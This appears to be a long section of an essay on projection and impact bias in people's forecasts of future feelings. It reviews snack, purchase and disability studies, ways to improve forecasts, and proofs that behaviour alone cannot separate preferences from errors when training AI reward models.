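If Read and van Leeuwen had visited only after lunch, they would have known that 56% of full people choose an unhealthy snack for a time when they will be hungry, and that 26% choose one for a time when they will be full. These figures fit an α of 0 with a true share of 56%, an α of 0.25 with a true share of 66%, and an α of 0.5 with a true share of 86% equally well. Visiting a thousand more offices after lunch would make the 56% estimate more precise but would not help choose among these explanations.

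Visiting in the afternoon as well solves the problem, provided the formula is right. Two groups forecast the same future from different present states, so the future part of the formula is the same for both and cancels when one forecast is subtracted from the other. What remains is:

α = (forecast from state 1 − forecast from state 2) / (u(c, state 1) − u(c, state 2))

The numerator is how much the forecasts differ, and the denominator is how much present tastes differ, so the ratio can be calculated without observing future tastes. When the data are comparisons, the rationality parameter β also cancels, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, as long as raters are equally reliable in both states.

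Projection bias can be measured by comparing forecasts made in two present states, neither of which has to match the future one. Schilbach describes a study by Badger and colleagues of 13 people recovering from heroin addiction who regularly took buprenorphine, a substitute that prevents withdrawal symptoms. The researchers asked the most they would pay for an extra dose. For a dose the following week, the median price was $60 when they were asked two hours before a scheduled dose and $35 when they were asked straight after one. For a dose later the same day, the prices were $75 and $50. If the same-day prices reflect present tastes, both differences are $25 and α is 1, the highest value the formula allows. The exact figure deserves little weight because the study had only 13 people and the same-day price was itself a forecast a few hours ahead, but a developer could ask raters the same pair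 of questions.

The dialysis ratings don't determine α because they lack the second state. Healthy people guess 0.39 and patients themselves report 0.56, but a developer would also need to know the value of life on dialysis for someone who hasn't adapted to it at all. If that value is 0.2, α is 0.47, and if it is 0, α is 0.30. A larger survey of healthy people wouldn't supply the missing value, since they are all equally unaccustomed to dialysis, but reports from patients in their first days of treatment might.

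Loewenstein and colleagues note that economic data with one decision per person reveal little about projection bias, because in a one-off decision someone with the bias still acts on consistent preferences, though these are predicted preferences. This agrees with the general proofs that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors. Varying the present state helps only because, under the formula, a state that will have passed by the time of consumption should not affect an accurate forecaster's choice.

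If the future will contain the same mix of states as the ratings, a developer can skip the estimate by averaging ratings collected at all hours. In the snack data, the four groups chose an unhealthy snack 50.5% of the time on average, close to the 52% that Loewenstein and colleagues' reading gives for people who are hungry half the time. But for a future in which everyone is hungry, the average forecast is 67% and the target is 78%. Averaging would leave a similar error in ratings of dialysis, or of any other future in which people have adapted to something the raters have not.

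### What people chose when the snacks arrived

The two-state method assumes that present tastes are known, but even for snacks they are open to dispute. A week after the first visit, Read and van Leeuwen returned with the full selection and let everyone choose again. Their figures on switching imply that 92% of the people who were hungry on both visits now took an unhealthy snack, up from 78% the first time. Among those who were full on both visits, the share rose from 26% to 70%. Almost everyone who had first picked an unhealthy snack stayed with an unhealthy choice.

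Projection bias cannot explain these changes. When s and s′ are the same, the formula gives a correct forecast for any α, so someone who was equally hungry both times should have made the same choice. Read and van Leeuwen don't regard the change as a forecasting error. A hungry person choosing for a hungry afternoon could judge by her current appetite, so she probably knew what she would want. They compare her to a smoker who promises to quit after one last cigarette, since both ask their future selves for self-control they won't exercise now.

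This interpretation matters for the group that was hungry at first and full later. In advance, 42% of them chose an unhealthy snack. The correction lowers that to 21%, close to the share among full people choosing in advance for another time when they would be full. But when the snacks arrived, 82% of the group took an unhealthy one. The correction therefore moves the developer's estimate closer to people's considered plans and further from what they chose on the spot. Choice data can't settle whether earlier or later tastes should count, because that is a question about values.

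At delivery, about 90% of hungry people and 76% of full people took an unhealthy snack. Using these shares to measure present tastes raises the estimate of α on the logistic scale from 0.44 to 0.98 for forecasts of hunger, and from 0.31 to 0.69 for forecasts of fullness. Even these second choices were an imperfect measure, because people seem to have been influenced by what they had picked a week before.

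### Coats, cars and air conditioners

Inverse reinforcement learning would learn from purchases instead of questionnaires, which adds a complication. Suppose a winter coat costs $110 and is worth an average of $1 a day over 100 days of wear, so it isn't worth buying. On a bitterly cold day, it feels worth $1.50 a day. With an α of 0.4, the shopper predicts a total value of $120 and buys it. On a mild day, when it feels worth 50 cents a day, she predicts $80 and doesn't buy it, but she can still come back and buy it on a colder day.

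Shoppers can correct a mistaken refusal on a later visit but often can't undo a mistaken purchase. Loewenstein and colleagues show that this asymmetry produces too many purchases on average. A value model trained on such purchases would learn mostly from moments when people overrated the product, so it would overrate the product too.

Returned goods can reveal projection bias because the same person judges the same item twice. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied catalogue orders of cold-weather items. If customers project the day's cold onto the rest of the winter, they should be most likely to return items they ordered on the coldest days. They estimate that the probability of a return rises by 3.95 percent when the temperature on the day of the order is 30°F lower. If this is a relative increase, a return rate of 10% would become 10.4%.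 Returns also help distinguish projection bias from the possibility that cold weather simply reminds people to replace an old coat, since those shoppers would have no particular reason to return the new one.

The size of this effect on returns depends on α, on how much the weather changes people's taste for coats, and on the cost and trouble of sending a parcel back. A weak bias with a large change in taste could produce the same effect as a strong bias with a small one. Separating these influences requires a structural model, which describes the customer's decision explicitly and estimates its parameters together. Conlin and colleagues fitted one to measure the size of the bias.

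Weather seems to influence car purchases too, even though cars cost far more than coats. *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Busse, Pope and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 40 million vehicle transactions. According to Schilbach's summary of the results, people buy more convertibles in good weather and more four-wheel drives in bad weather. They are also more likely to return a convertible bought in good weather or a four-wheel drive bought in bad weather.

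Busse and colleagues consider projection bias alongside two other explanations, and each would call for a different correction. Under projection bias, the buyer overestimates how much she will enjoy the convertible in November, so a developer should subtract part of her present enthusiasm. Under salience, sunshine draws her attention to the folding roof and away from the boot space, so the developer should reduce the weight of whatever stood out. Under present bias, she gives extra weight to immediate rewards. She might forecast November accurately but care a lot about the drive home, in which case correcting her forecast would introduce an error.

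A study of household appliances strengthens the case for the attention explanation. In *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables*, Bonan, Cattaneo and colleagues (2023) found that shops sell more air conditioners on hot days and fewer clothes dryers on hot, windy days. They found no effect on sales of appliances whose usefulness doesn't depend on the weather. These results fit projection bias well. But in hot weather people also searched less before choosing an air conditioner, and the additional units sold were less efficient models. The projection formula describes how much a shopper values a product, so it doesn't by itself predict how long she will search. Bonan and colleagues conclude that models of memory and attention can explain the pattern.

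Loewenstein and colleagues also cite DellaVigna and Malmendier's study of three health clubs, in which members on a flat monthly fee paid $17 per visit and those on a yearly fee paid $15, although they could have bought visits for $10 each. New members may assume their enthusiasm will last. DellaVigna and Malmendier instead argue that members overestimate their future self-control, and Loewenstein and colleagues concede that this better explains why people put off cancelling.

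Schilbach points out that separating overestimated self-control from projection bias requires variation in both the person's state and the timing of the choice. Overestimated self-control makes advance choices differ from on-the-spot choices even when the person's state is the same, while projection bias makes advance choices depend on the person's present state. Read and van Leeuwen varied both state and timing and found both effects, so their small experiment is more useful for building a bias model than data on 40 million car sales, where the weather on the day of purchase could have affected buyers in several ways.

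### States that nobody has been in

Hunger and weather are mild, familiar states that soon pass. Much of the field research is about weather, including *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor-Movie Tickets* (Buchheim and Kolaska, 2017). To correct ratings of unfamiliar futures, a developer would have to assume that the degree of projection bias found for snacks and mugs, an α of about 0.4, also holds for much larger changes.

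Loewenstein and colleagues warn against this. They call the version with a single α too restrictive as a general definition, because it implies that someone who has never taken cocaine predicts an addict's tastes as well as she predicts her own tastes when thirsty. It also doesn't allow full people to predict hunger well while hungry people predict fullness badly. Their more general version lacks these restrictions, but a developer who used it would have to estimate more quantities.

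Smoking is a larger change of state, and the evidence about it is harder to interpret. Among high school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15% predicted that they might be smoking in five years, and 42% were. These students seem to have failed to imagine being addicted. But students who already smoked more than a pack a day also guessed too low. Of these, 68% expected to be smoking in five years, and 80% still smoked at least half a pack a day. They were already addicted, so Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that some of the error in both groups comes from overconfidence about self-control. An α fitted to the occasional smokers would include the effect of that overconfidence and be too high.

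Using more experienced raters may not help. In another trading experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people made offers to owners of an object over five rounds and learned after each round whether they had bid too low. Their bids improved, but started too low again when the experimenters substituted a new object of similar value. The buyers had learned the price of one object, but not that owners generally value things more than buyers do.

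The formula may not fit some experiences. Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as a possible exception, because people seem to expect to get used to it but instead grow more irritated. Suppose a noisy street feels like −2 to a resident today, she expects it to feel like −1 in a year, and it actually feels like −3. Her forecast isn't between her present and future tastes, so no α from 0 to 1 describes it. Correcting her forecast with the average α from the snack data would move it from −1 to about −0.4, even further from −3.

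A developer can catch an error like this only by comparing forecasts with what people report once they have been in the state. Cancer patients can provide such reports. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey in which 10% of healthy people said they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer, compared with 42% of people who had cancer. If raters are judging a future that differs from every life so far, none of them has experienced it, so the developer has no second present state from which to estimate α and no later reports against which to check it.

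## Experiments that try to improve people's forecasts

Dividing by k or solving for α corrects ratings after raters have given them. A developer could instead help raters forecast better, which would leave less error to model. Psychologists have tried several ways to do this, mostly with healthy people who imagine an illness or disability. Their results also offer clues about what causes the error, since an exercise that reduces it may be acting on the cause.

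A survey by Walsh and Ayton, which Coleman (2022) describes in *Affective forecasting*, gives an idea of how large forecasting errors can be. On a scale from 1 to 9, healthy people rated their own happiness at 6.3, and people with a chronic condition such as diabetes or epilepsy rated theirs at 5.9. Healthy people guessed that those with the conditions would be at 3.9. An exercise that fully corrected this error would raise the guess by exactly 2 points.

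### Thinking about the rest of life

If people exaggerate because they forget the rest of their lives, reminding them of it should help, as it did with the college football fans. Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this on disability in *Do Nonpatients Underestimate the Quality of Life Associated with Chronic Health Conditions* (2001). Members of the public rated what their quality of life would be with paraplegia, a below-the-knee amputation or partial blindness, and thought about how the condition would affect many areas of their lives. Across three experiments and ten versions of the questionnaire, ratings were reliably higher after this exercise only once, and the increase was small.

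Some estimates even moved away from patients' reports, according to Walsh's *Predicting the Impact of Health States on Well-being* (2009). In 2005, Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson revised the exercise so that people indicated how concrete parts of their lives would change, but it failed again.

Walsh's data suggest a reason. She asked students and university staff to imagine having lived with multiple sclerosis for at least a year, and analysed 196 responses. About half first rated eight parts of life from −3 (much worse than now) to 3 (much better). In one group, reading and television averaged −0.11, but holidays averaged −2.13 and physical recreation −2.21. The exercise was meant to take people's minds off the illness, but it had them list ways the illness would make their lives worse. This group then predicted an average happiness of 3.32, compared with 3.16 for people who skipped the exercise,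 a difference that could be due to chance.

She had more success when she first asked people to predict other things about themselves. In a study of 144 people, some predicted how trustworthy, friendly, boring and so on they would be with multiple sclerosis before they predicted their happiness. On a scale where 5 meant no change from today, their happiness forecasts averaged 3.86 (a drop of 1.14), compared with 2.61 (a drop of 2.39) for people who predicted happiness first. The exercise also roughly halved the expected drop in quality of life in another study, and it cut the expected gain from an £8 million lottery win by 28%. But it made no reliable difference when people rated their future happiness or quality of life directly, instead of rating how much it would change.

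Walsh's explanation is that people notice that the illness would not change their trustworthiness, and infer that it would change their happiness less than they had assumed. She also considers the possibility that their beliefs stay the same, but they may read the happiness question more narrowly because they have already expressed some of the harm in other answers. That would be another effect of wording, like the ones Levine and colleagues found.

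A milder forecast is also not necessarily more accurate, and Walsh had no reports from people with multiple sclerosis to check the forecasts against. If their happiness is 0.4 points lower, as in the survey of other conditions, the exercise cut the error from about 2.0 points to 0.7. If it is 1.5 points lower, the exercise turned a 0.9-point overestimate of the drop into a 0.4-point underestimate. Walsh assumes the true drop is close to zero because studies of other conditions found little or no difference. But Hiller (2023) reviewed the research in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* and concluded that people with disabilities have significantly lower well-being on average.

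### Thinking about adaptation

Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson had better results when they instead asked people to recall an emotionally difficult event and consider how their feelings about it had changed over time. People then rated life with paraplegia higher, which brought their ratings closer to patients' own reports. The researchers concluded that a failure to foresee adaptation explains more of the error in forecasts about health than focalism does.

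*The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation* (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel, 2005) tested a similar exercise in an online survey of 359 people. Participants weighed programmes that would save the lives of people with paraplegia against programmes that would save healthy people. Some considered patients who already had paraplegia, and others patients who would newly develop it. Half of each group first thought about their own ability to adapt, both to bad events in general and to paraplegia. The exercise raised the value they placed on the patients' lives, although the evidence was borderline for new paraplegia (p = 0.05).

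The exercise also brought the values for existing and new paraplegia to within 2% of each other. This suggests that people who skip it react partly to becoming paralysed, not only to living with paralysis. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* similarly argues that someone who reads a description of blindness may judge what it is like to go blind rather than to be blind.

The projection bias formula can represent this mistake. Suppose life with paraplegia is worth 0.8 to someone who has adapted and 0.3 to someone newly injured, on a scale where full health is 1. A healthy rater with an α of 0.6 forecasts 0.5. If the exercise lowers her α to 0.3, she forecasts 0.65, which halves her error. A developer who uses the exercise must also use the new α to correct her forecast. Correcting 0.65 with the old α of 0.6 gives (0.65 − 0.6 × 0.3) / 0.4, or about 1.18, which would make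 paraplegia better than full health.

The exercise doesn't always work. It had no significant effect in a 2008 follow-up by Damschroder and colleagues, which asked people what risk of death they would accept, or how many years of life they would give up, to avoid each of several conditions. McTaggart Cowan, Tsuchiya and O'Cathain (2010), in *The impact of disease adaptation information on general population values*, suspect the exercise was too general, because thinking about an old disappointment may not tell people much about living with a colostomy.

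In interviews with 200 people in two South Yorkshire towns, researchers played recordings of three patients talking about life with rheumatoid arthritis. One described struggling and hiding it from her family, another had taken up swimming, and the third had come to terms with the pain. Participants valued mild, moderate and severe arthritis on a rating scale, and by choosing between 25 years with the condition and fewer years in full health. Someone who considers 20 healthy years as good as 25 years with the condition gives it a value of 20/25, or 0.8.

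Half the participants gave values before and after hearing the recordings, and they raised their values for most of the conditions. They might have done so to please the interviewer, so the other half gave values only after hearing the recordings. The two groups' values after the recordings did not differ reliably, which makes that explanation less likely. However, the recordings may have been too cheerful, because they came from a patient support website that McTaggart Cowan and colleagues acknowledge may lean towards positive stories.

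### Using another person's report

A more drastic approach is to replace the rater's imagination with another person's report of the same experience. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009), 25 students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. As Walsh describes it, women made better predictions when they knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with the same man than when they had his profile and photograph. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation, and again did better with another student's reaction than with information about the event. Unlike most of the work on illness, these experiments compared each forecast with the same person's later feelings, so they measured whether forecasts were more accurate, not just milder.

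Another person's report is a better forecast than one's own when people react similarly but predict their reactions badly. Suppose women's enjoyment of a date with the same man varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. One woman's rating will then miss another's by about 1.4 points (root mean square), and the average of a hundred women's ratings will miss hers by about 1.0. If a woman's own forecast is typically 2 points too high, even one stranger's rating is more accurate. If it is only half a point too high and she knows her own taste in men, she should rely on her own forecast.

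Both the participants and independent judges expected information about the event to produce better forecasts than other people's reports would. Time reports that people preferred their own predictions even after learning how poor such predictions tend to be. Raters who are shown other people's reports are therefore likely to give them too little weight.

The arthritis interviews may be an example. After hearing the recordings, one group also saw the values that patients had given, and changed only its time trade-off value for severe arthritis. McTaggart Cowan and colleagues think the group had already learned what it needed from the recordings. Another possible explanation is that the group didn't trust the patients' values.

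Walsh found that information about patients' happiness reduced the bias in health forecasts, but that it helped less when people also read a description of the condition. The developer of a value model can't withhold that description, because it is what the rater is rating. It would be simpler to leave the rater out and train the model directly on people's reports of their own happiness, at least for outcomes that enough people have experienced.

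### Labels that make forecasts worse

Raters may also have to judge how a future would feel to other people, and extra information about those people can make forecasts less accurate. In five experiments, Lau, Morewedge and Cikara (2016, *Overcorrection for Social-Categorization Information Moderates Impact Bias in Affective Forecasting*) told some forecasters which group a person belonged to. In the first experiment, described in their conference poster, 1,042 Democrats and Republicans predicted how people would feel right after their party won or lost the US Senate majority in 2014. Forecasts about an unspecified person did not differ reliably from what voters reported, but forecasts about "a Democrat" or "a Republican" were too extreme, even when the forecaster belonged to the same party.

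The pattern held for 309 Harvard and Yale fans predicting reactions to a lost football game. The other three experiments, with 512, 1,445 and 545 Democrats and Republicans, used a word-search tournament in which the losing side's opponents received a $200 donation. In one, people forecast similar reactions for themselves and for an unspecified person. In another, time pressure made forecasts about labelled people less extreme and more accurate, but it did not make forecasts about unspecified people less extreme. Forecasters apparently start with a reasonable guess and, if they have time, adjust it too far because of the label. Asking raters to reflect longer could therefore make this error worse.

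In the last experiment, forecasters ranked the person they had in mind as about average among 100 of that person's peers, which suggests they were picturing a stereotype of the group and not an unusually fanatical member. For illness, Walsh proposes instead that people imagine an extreme case, such as a patient who is coping very badly, and treat it as typical. She gave 262 people a short tutorial on averages and extreme ratings, using film reviews as the example, and their forecasts about people with health conditions became less extreme. But a reminder that people vary could moderate forecasts based on either a stereotype or an extreme case, so this result doesn't show which one they had in mind.

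The forecasts about an unspecified person were accurate, but they were about feelings right after the event, which people tend to predict best, so they should not reassure a developer too much. It is still easy to follow the practical advice that a question about a future society should not attach a group label to the people in it unless the label matters.

### Language models as forecasters

A language model might serve as Gilbert's neighbour on a larger scale, because it has learned from many people's descriptions of how events felt. The text it learned from also contains mistaken forecasts and stereotypes. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy).

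People in the same kind of experiment rate gains and losses about equally strongly, but most of the models rated gains more strongly. Gemini 3 Flash put wins of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. A model with no training on human preferences also rated gains more strongly, so the cause may be ordinary text, where positive emotion words are more common than negative ones. A developer who replaced human forecasts with these ratings would replace the human bias with a bias toward gains.

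The ratings also depended on what else was in the prompt. Marks and Vollberg tested two of the models with several prompt formats. When these models rated each amount separately, the curves fitted to their ratings implied that a £10 win would feel about 1.5 times as good as a £1 win. When they rated all the amounts in one list, the ratio was about nine.

The models answered in the first person about how the outcomes would feel. Predicting a particular user's feelings is a different task, which Marks and Vollberg leave to future work. A fair test would have people and models forecast the same person's reaction, then compare both forecasts with what that person reports.

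### Choosing a mechanism for the bias model

For lasting conditions, the results of the exercises support a bias model with a term for unforeseen adaptation, but they don't rule out a term for attention. The life-domain exercise may have failed because it directed attention to losses, in which case it is weak evidence about focalism. Walsh also cites work by Ayton and colleagues, whose participants made milder forecasts about HIV after considering a day in the life of someone who has it. A developer could include both terms and give the attention term more weight for passing events, such as a football result.

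The adaptation term must also allow for people who adapt less than they expect, or not at all. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, report that patients with chronic pain rate life with pain as worse than other people do. Coleman describes a survey in which people expected others to adapt more easily to depression than to paraplegia, when the reverse is true. Many physical disabilities don't demand constant attention, whereas a mood disorder is often on a person's mind. An exercise that encourages raters to think about adaptation would make their ratings of pain or depression less accurate.

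Patients can make this mistake about their own futures. In two studies, *After Adversity Strikes* (Peeters, Smith and colleagues, 2012) found that people with new disabilities expected their well-being to improve considerably but later reported little improvement. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* raises the possibility that they did improve but had begun to use the rating scale differently, since patients recovering from surgery also reported no improvement. Walsh cites evidence against a general shift in how patients use the scale. Lung patients rated their own disease less harshly than healthy people did, but rated other illnesses and misfortunes the same. However, this evidence compares patients with healthy people, so it can't rule out a shift within one patient over time.

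Raters judging a future that nobody has lived in can't consult people who have experienced it. For example, retired people and lottery winners can describe life without a job, but they live among people who have one, so their reports may not carry over to a society in which no one needs to work. The adaptation exercises don't solve this problem. Researchers could encourage people to think about adapting to paraplegia because patients had already reported that they do adapt. Nobody knows whether people would get used to a world without work, as many do to paralysis, or find it harder to bear each year, as can happen with noise. If the developer prompts raters to expect adaptation, the ratings will partly reflect the developer's guess.

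## Proofs that behaviour does not separate preferences from errors

Several proofs show that, without further assumptions, a developer who cannot check forecasts against experience cannot identify the errors from ratings alone, even by collecting many ratings and choosing the bias model that fits best. The simplest proof uses only the choice formula.

### What comparisons reveal about k

Suppose impact bias multiplies every value by the same impact factor k. A rater who compares A with B then compares k × r(A) with k × r(B), and the formula becomes:

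P(A over B) = logistic(β(k × r(A) − k × r(B))) = logistic(βk × (r(A) − r(B)))

The rationality parameter β and the impact factor k appear only as a product. If that product is 2, raters may choose reliably without exaggerating (β = 2, k = 1), or exaggerate twofold and choose less reliably (β = 1, k = 2). Both explanations predict the same choice probabilities for every comparison, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in reward models that score an outcome by adding up its weighted qualities, and removes it by requiring the weights to sum to 1. This constraint makes the estimates unique by fixing their unit, but it doesn't show whether raters exaggerate.

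Removing a uniform k would not change the ranking anyway.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, finds the same limit when β reflects how attentive the rater is. A nearly even split between two answers may mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. Response times provide separate evidence that might help a developer estimate β. In an experiment that Xing analyses, 25 people made 31,854 comparisons of tilted bars, taking 2.2 seconds on average when the bars matched the target equally well and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But response times would reflect how different two futures seem to the rater, so an exaggerated difference would look like a real one.

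The ranking can be wrong when k differs between options. Suppose zero represents no change, and a rater's true values are −4 for life with an amputation and −6 for life with chronic pain. She exaggerates the amputation by a factor of 2 and judges the pain correctly, so her ratings are −8 and −6. With β = 1, she chooses the pain 88% of the time. An unbiased rater whose true values are −8 and −6 would choose it equally often. Halving the amputation score would correct the ranking for the biased rater but make it wrong for the unbiased one.

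Knowing the range of k would help determine which future is worse. If every k lay between 1 and 1.3, the amputation would be worth between −8 and −6.2 and the pain between −6 and −4.6, so the amputation would be worse in every case. If k could be anywhere from 1 to 2, the ranges would be −8 to −4 and −6 to −3, and either future could be worse. The values of k calculated from forecasting experiments run from 0.8 to 20, a range far too wide to show which future is worse.

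Inconsistent choices sometimes expose a distortion. If the choices come from a single set of scores, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C must equal A's lead over C. Xing shows that attention that varies between pairs generally breaks this rule. Such attention can even make a reward model rank a worse option above a better one when most raters choose correctly on every pair. In 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from language models, Xing found more inconsistency than chance would produce, though pooling votes from different people could also have caused it.

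This test cannot detect exaggeration that varies between futures. Each future still has one distorted score, so the leads add up. A rater whose scores are −8 and −6 passes whether or not she exaggerates.

### Why any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extend the problem from a single multiplier to every possible kind of error. They describe a person with three objects:

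- Her policy, π, lists what she would do in every situation.
- Her reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1.
- Her planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, errors included.

A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching her for longer would not tell the observer anything more. Ratings fit this framework because giving a rating is an action. If she rates the amputation −8 and the pain −6, her values could be −4 and −6 with a planner that doubles the first, or −8 and −6 with a planner that distorts neither.

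Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof pairs any reward function R with a planner p that produces the policy π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π. For example, one could claim that a woman who works late to win a promotion wants to be passed over, and that her planner makes her work late regardless. The theorem's other half is that any planner able to produce π does so for some reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and only those planners that could never have produced it.

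Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour already knew of milder ambiguities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that assume people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. Even under this assumption, many reward functions explain the same choices. An observer could resolve this ambiguity, except for the reward's zero point and unit, by watching an optimal person in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that more environments need not help when the planner is unknown, because the planner could err differently in each one.

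### How bad the wrong reward can be

When an AI system acts on a wrong reward function, its regret is how far its policy falls short of the best policy under the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound on regret from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. It shows that for any policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

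Suppose the best policy earns 10 under a reward function R, the worst earns 0, and no other reward function allows a larger gap. A system whose policy earns 7 has a regret of 3 if R is the true reward function. If the true one is −R, the same policy earns −7 and the best policy earns 0, so the regret is 7. The two regrets add up to 10 for any policy, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Behaviour alone rules out neither R nor −R, so the system cannot guarantee a regret below 5.

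This is a bound on the worst case. A developer who considers −R very unlikely can still expect small regret, but she didn't get that belief from the person's behaviour.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for two possible worlds that produce the same records but call for different actions. Any procedure that relies only on those records is wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. Suppose a procedure takes the ratings of −8 and −6 and outputs that the amputation is worse 70% of the time. It is right 70% of the time if the rater is unbiased and 30% of the time if she doubled the amputation's rating. According to the paper, this doesn't make learning preferences impossible, but more of the same data cannot replace data that would distinguish the two worlds.

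### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

A planner that ignores its reward function seems contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations in favour of simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that it fails here. They start with three explanations that fit any policy and are plainly unreasonable, which they call degenerate:

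- The person wants nothing. Every action has a reward of 0, and her planner produces π anyway.
- She wants to do exactly what she does. Each action in π has a reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and her planner picks the highest reward.
- She wants to avoid everything she does. Each action in π has a reward of −1, every other action has a reward of 0, and her planner picks the lowest reward.

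An AI system that acted on the first explanation would have no reason to prefer one outcome over another. If it acted on the second, it would help her repeat all her mistakes. If it acted on the third, it would steer her away from everything she chooses.

Every explanation also has a sign-flipped version, in which each reward has the opposite sign and the planner restores the original sign before it plans. The policy stays the same, but the person appears to want the opposite.

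Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker in which exactly opposite rewards lead to the same action. Alice has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards.

To compare explanations for simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. Their argument has two steps:

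1. Running a planner on its reward function gives the policy, and the instruction to do so is short. A compatible pair therefore can't have a much shorter program than the policy itself.
2. A program for the policy becomes a program for any of the degenerate pairs with a few extra lines. These pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible.

Suppose the shortest program for the policy is 1,000,000 bits long, and each of these additions takes at most 100 bits. Then every compatible pair takes at least 999,900 bits, and each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

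The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. The simplest pair would then be the right one, but only because the inventor had built that answer into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which turning a compatible pair into a degenerate one, or flipping its signs, adds at most a small number of bits, c. For these languages, they prove that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair and that a sign-flipped pair is within c bits of the original. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is an open problem, but ordinary programming languages can reverse a sign or find the largest number in a list with very little code.

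A gap of c bits can still matter, because if each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, a 10-bit gap favours the shorter one by about 1,000 to 1. But the theorem does not show which of two sign-flipped pairs is shorter. Code that searches for the lowest number is as short as code that searches for the highest, so the wrong pair could be the shorter one.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the explanation that the person wants nothing, because its planner runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it doesn't exclude a combination in which the person wants nothing in some situations and wants exactly what she does in the rest.

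### The part that remains a conjecture

These theorems show that unreasonable explanations are simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the reasonable explanation, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's values and biases, is much more complex. They support this with informal arguments.

One argument is that a reasonable planner-reward pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. An adequate planner would have to account for why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

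They also argue that any account of someone's errors depends on who is judging. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair would therefore contain information about the judge as well as the behaviour. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive values from behaviour, and nobody has found one.

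The weakness of these arguments is that human behaviour is complex too. If it results from values passing through biased reasoning, the shortest program for the policy might contain both, and the reasonable pair of values and biased reasoning could be as short as any other. Physics also has degenerate explanations. One could describe the history of the universe as an empty initial state plus a law that lists everything that ever happens, yet physicists still find simplicity useful when they look for laws.

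The comparison with physics is imperfect, because simplicity helps physicists predict what they have not yet observed, whereas an observer who knows a person's whole policy has nothing left to predict. She still has to decide how far each action falls short of what the person wanted, and nobody has found a short program that derives this from the policy. The conjecture therefore seems plausible but is unproved. Even if it is false, the reasonable pair still has a sign-flipped alternative whose complexity is within c bits of its own.

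The amputation example shows how simplicity can favour the wrong answer. An account without bias needs only two numbers, −8 and −6, while an account with bias needs two values and an extra factor for the amputation. Unless one general rule explains many such factors, a preference for simplicity would leave the forecasting error in place.

### Goal inference with unlimited data

Christiano had already argued in 2015 that unlimited data would not solve the problem. He imagined an observer who has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and who has to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical obstacle, and he considered it wide open even for a person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

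He thought ordinary progress in AI would probably make human behaviour fairly easy to predict without solving this problem. He also doubted that a model of human imperfections would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Cognitive science might one day supply the answer, but he thought it more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

Christiano allows an exception for narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Inferring goals might work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city. The snack experiment in Amsterdam fits this exception, since one value of α explained much of the difference between hungry and full people, but rating an imagined society is much closer to designing a city.

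His essay relies on the lack of any convincing solution, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is a proof. In both, the observer can know how the person would answer any question, including "Was that a mistake?", but would still need a reason to trust the answer.

### Assumptions that narrow the answers

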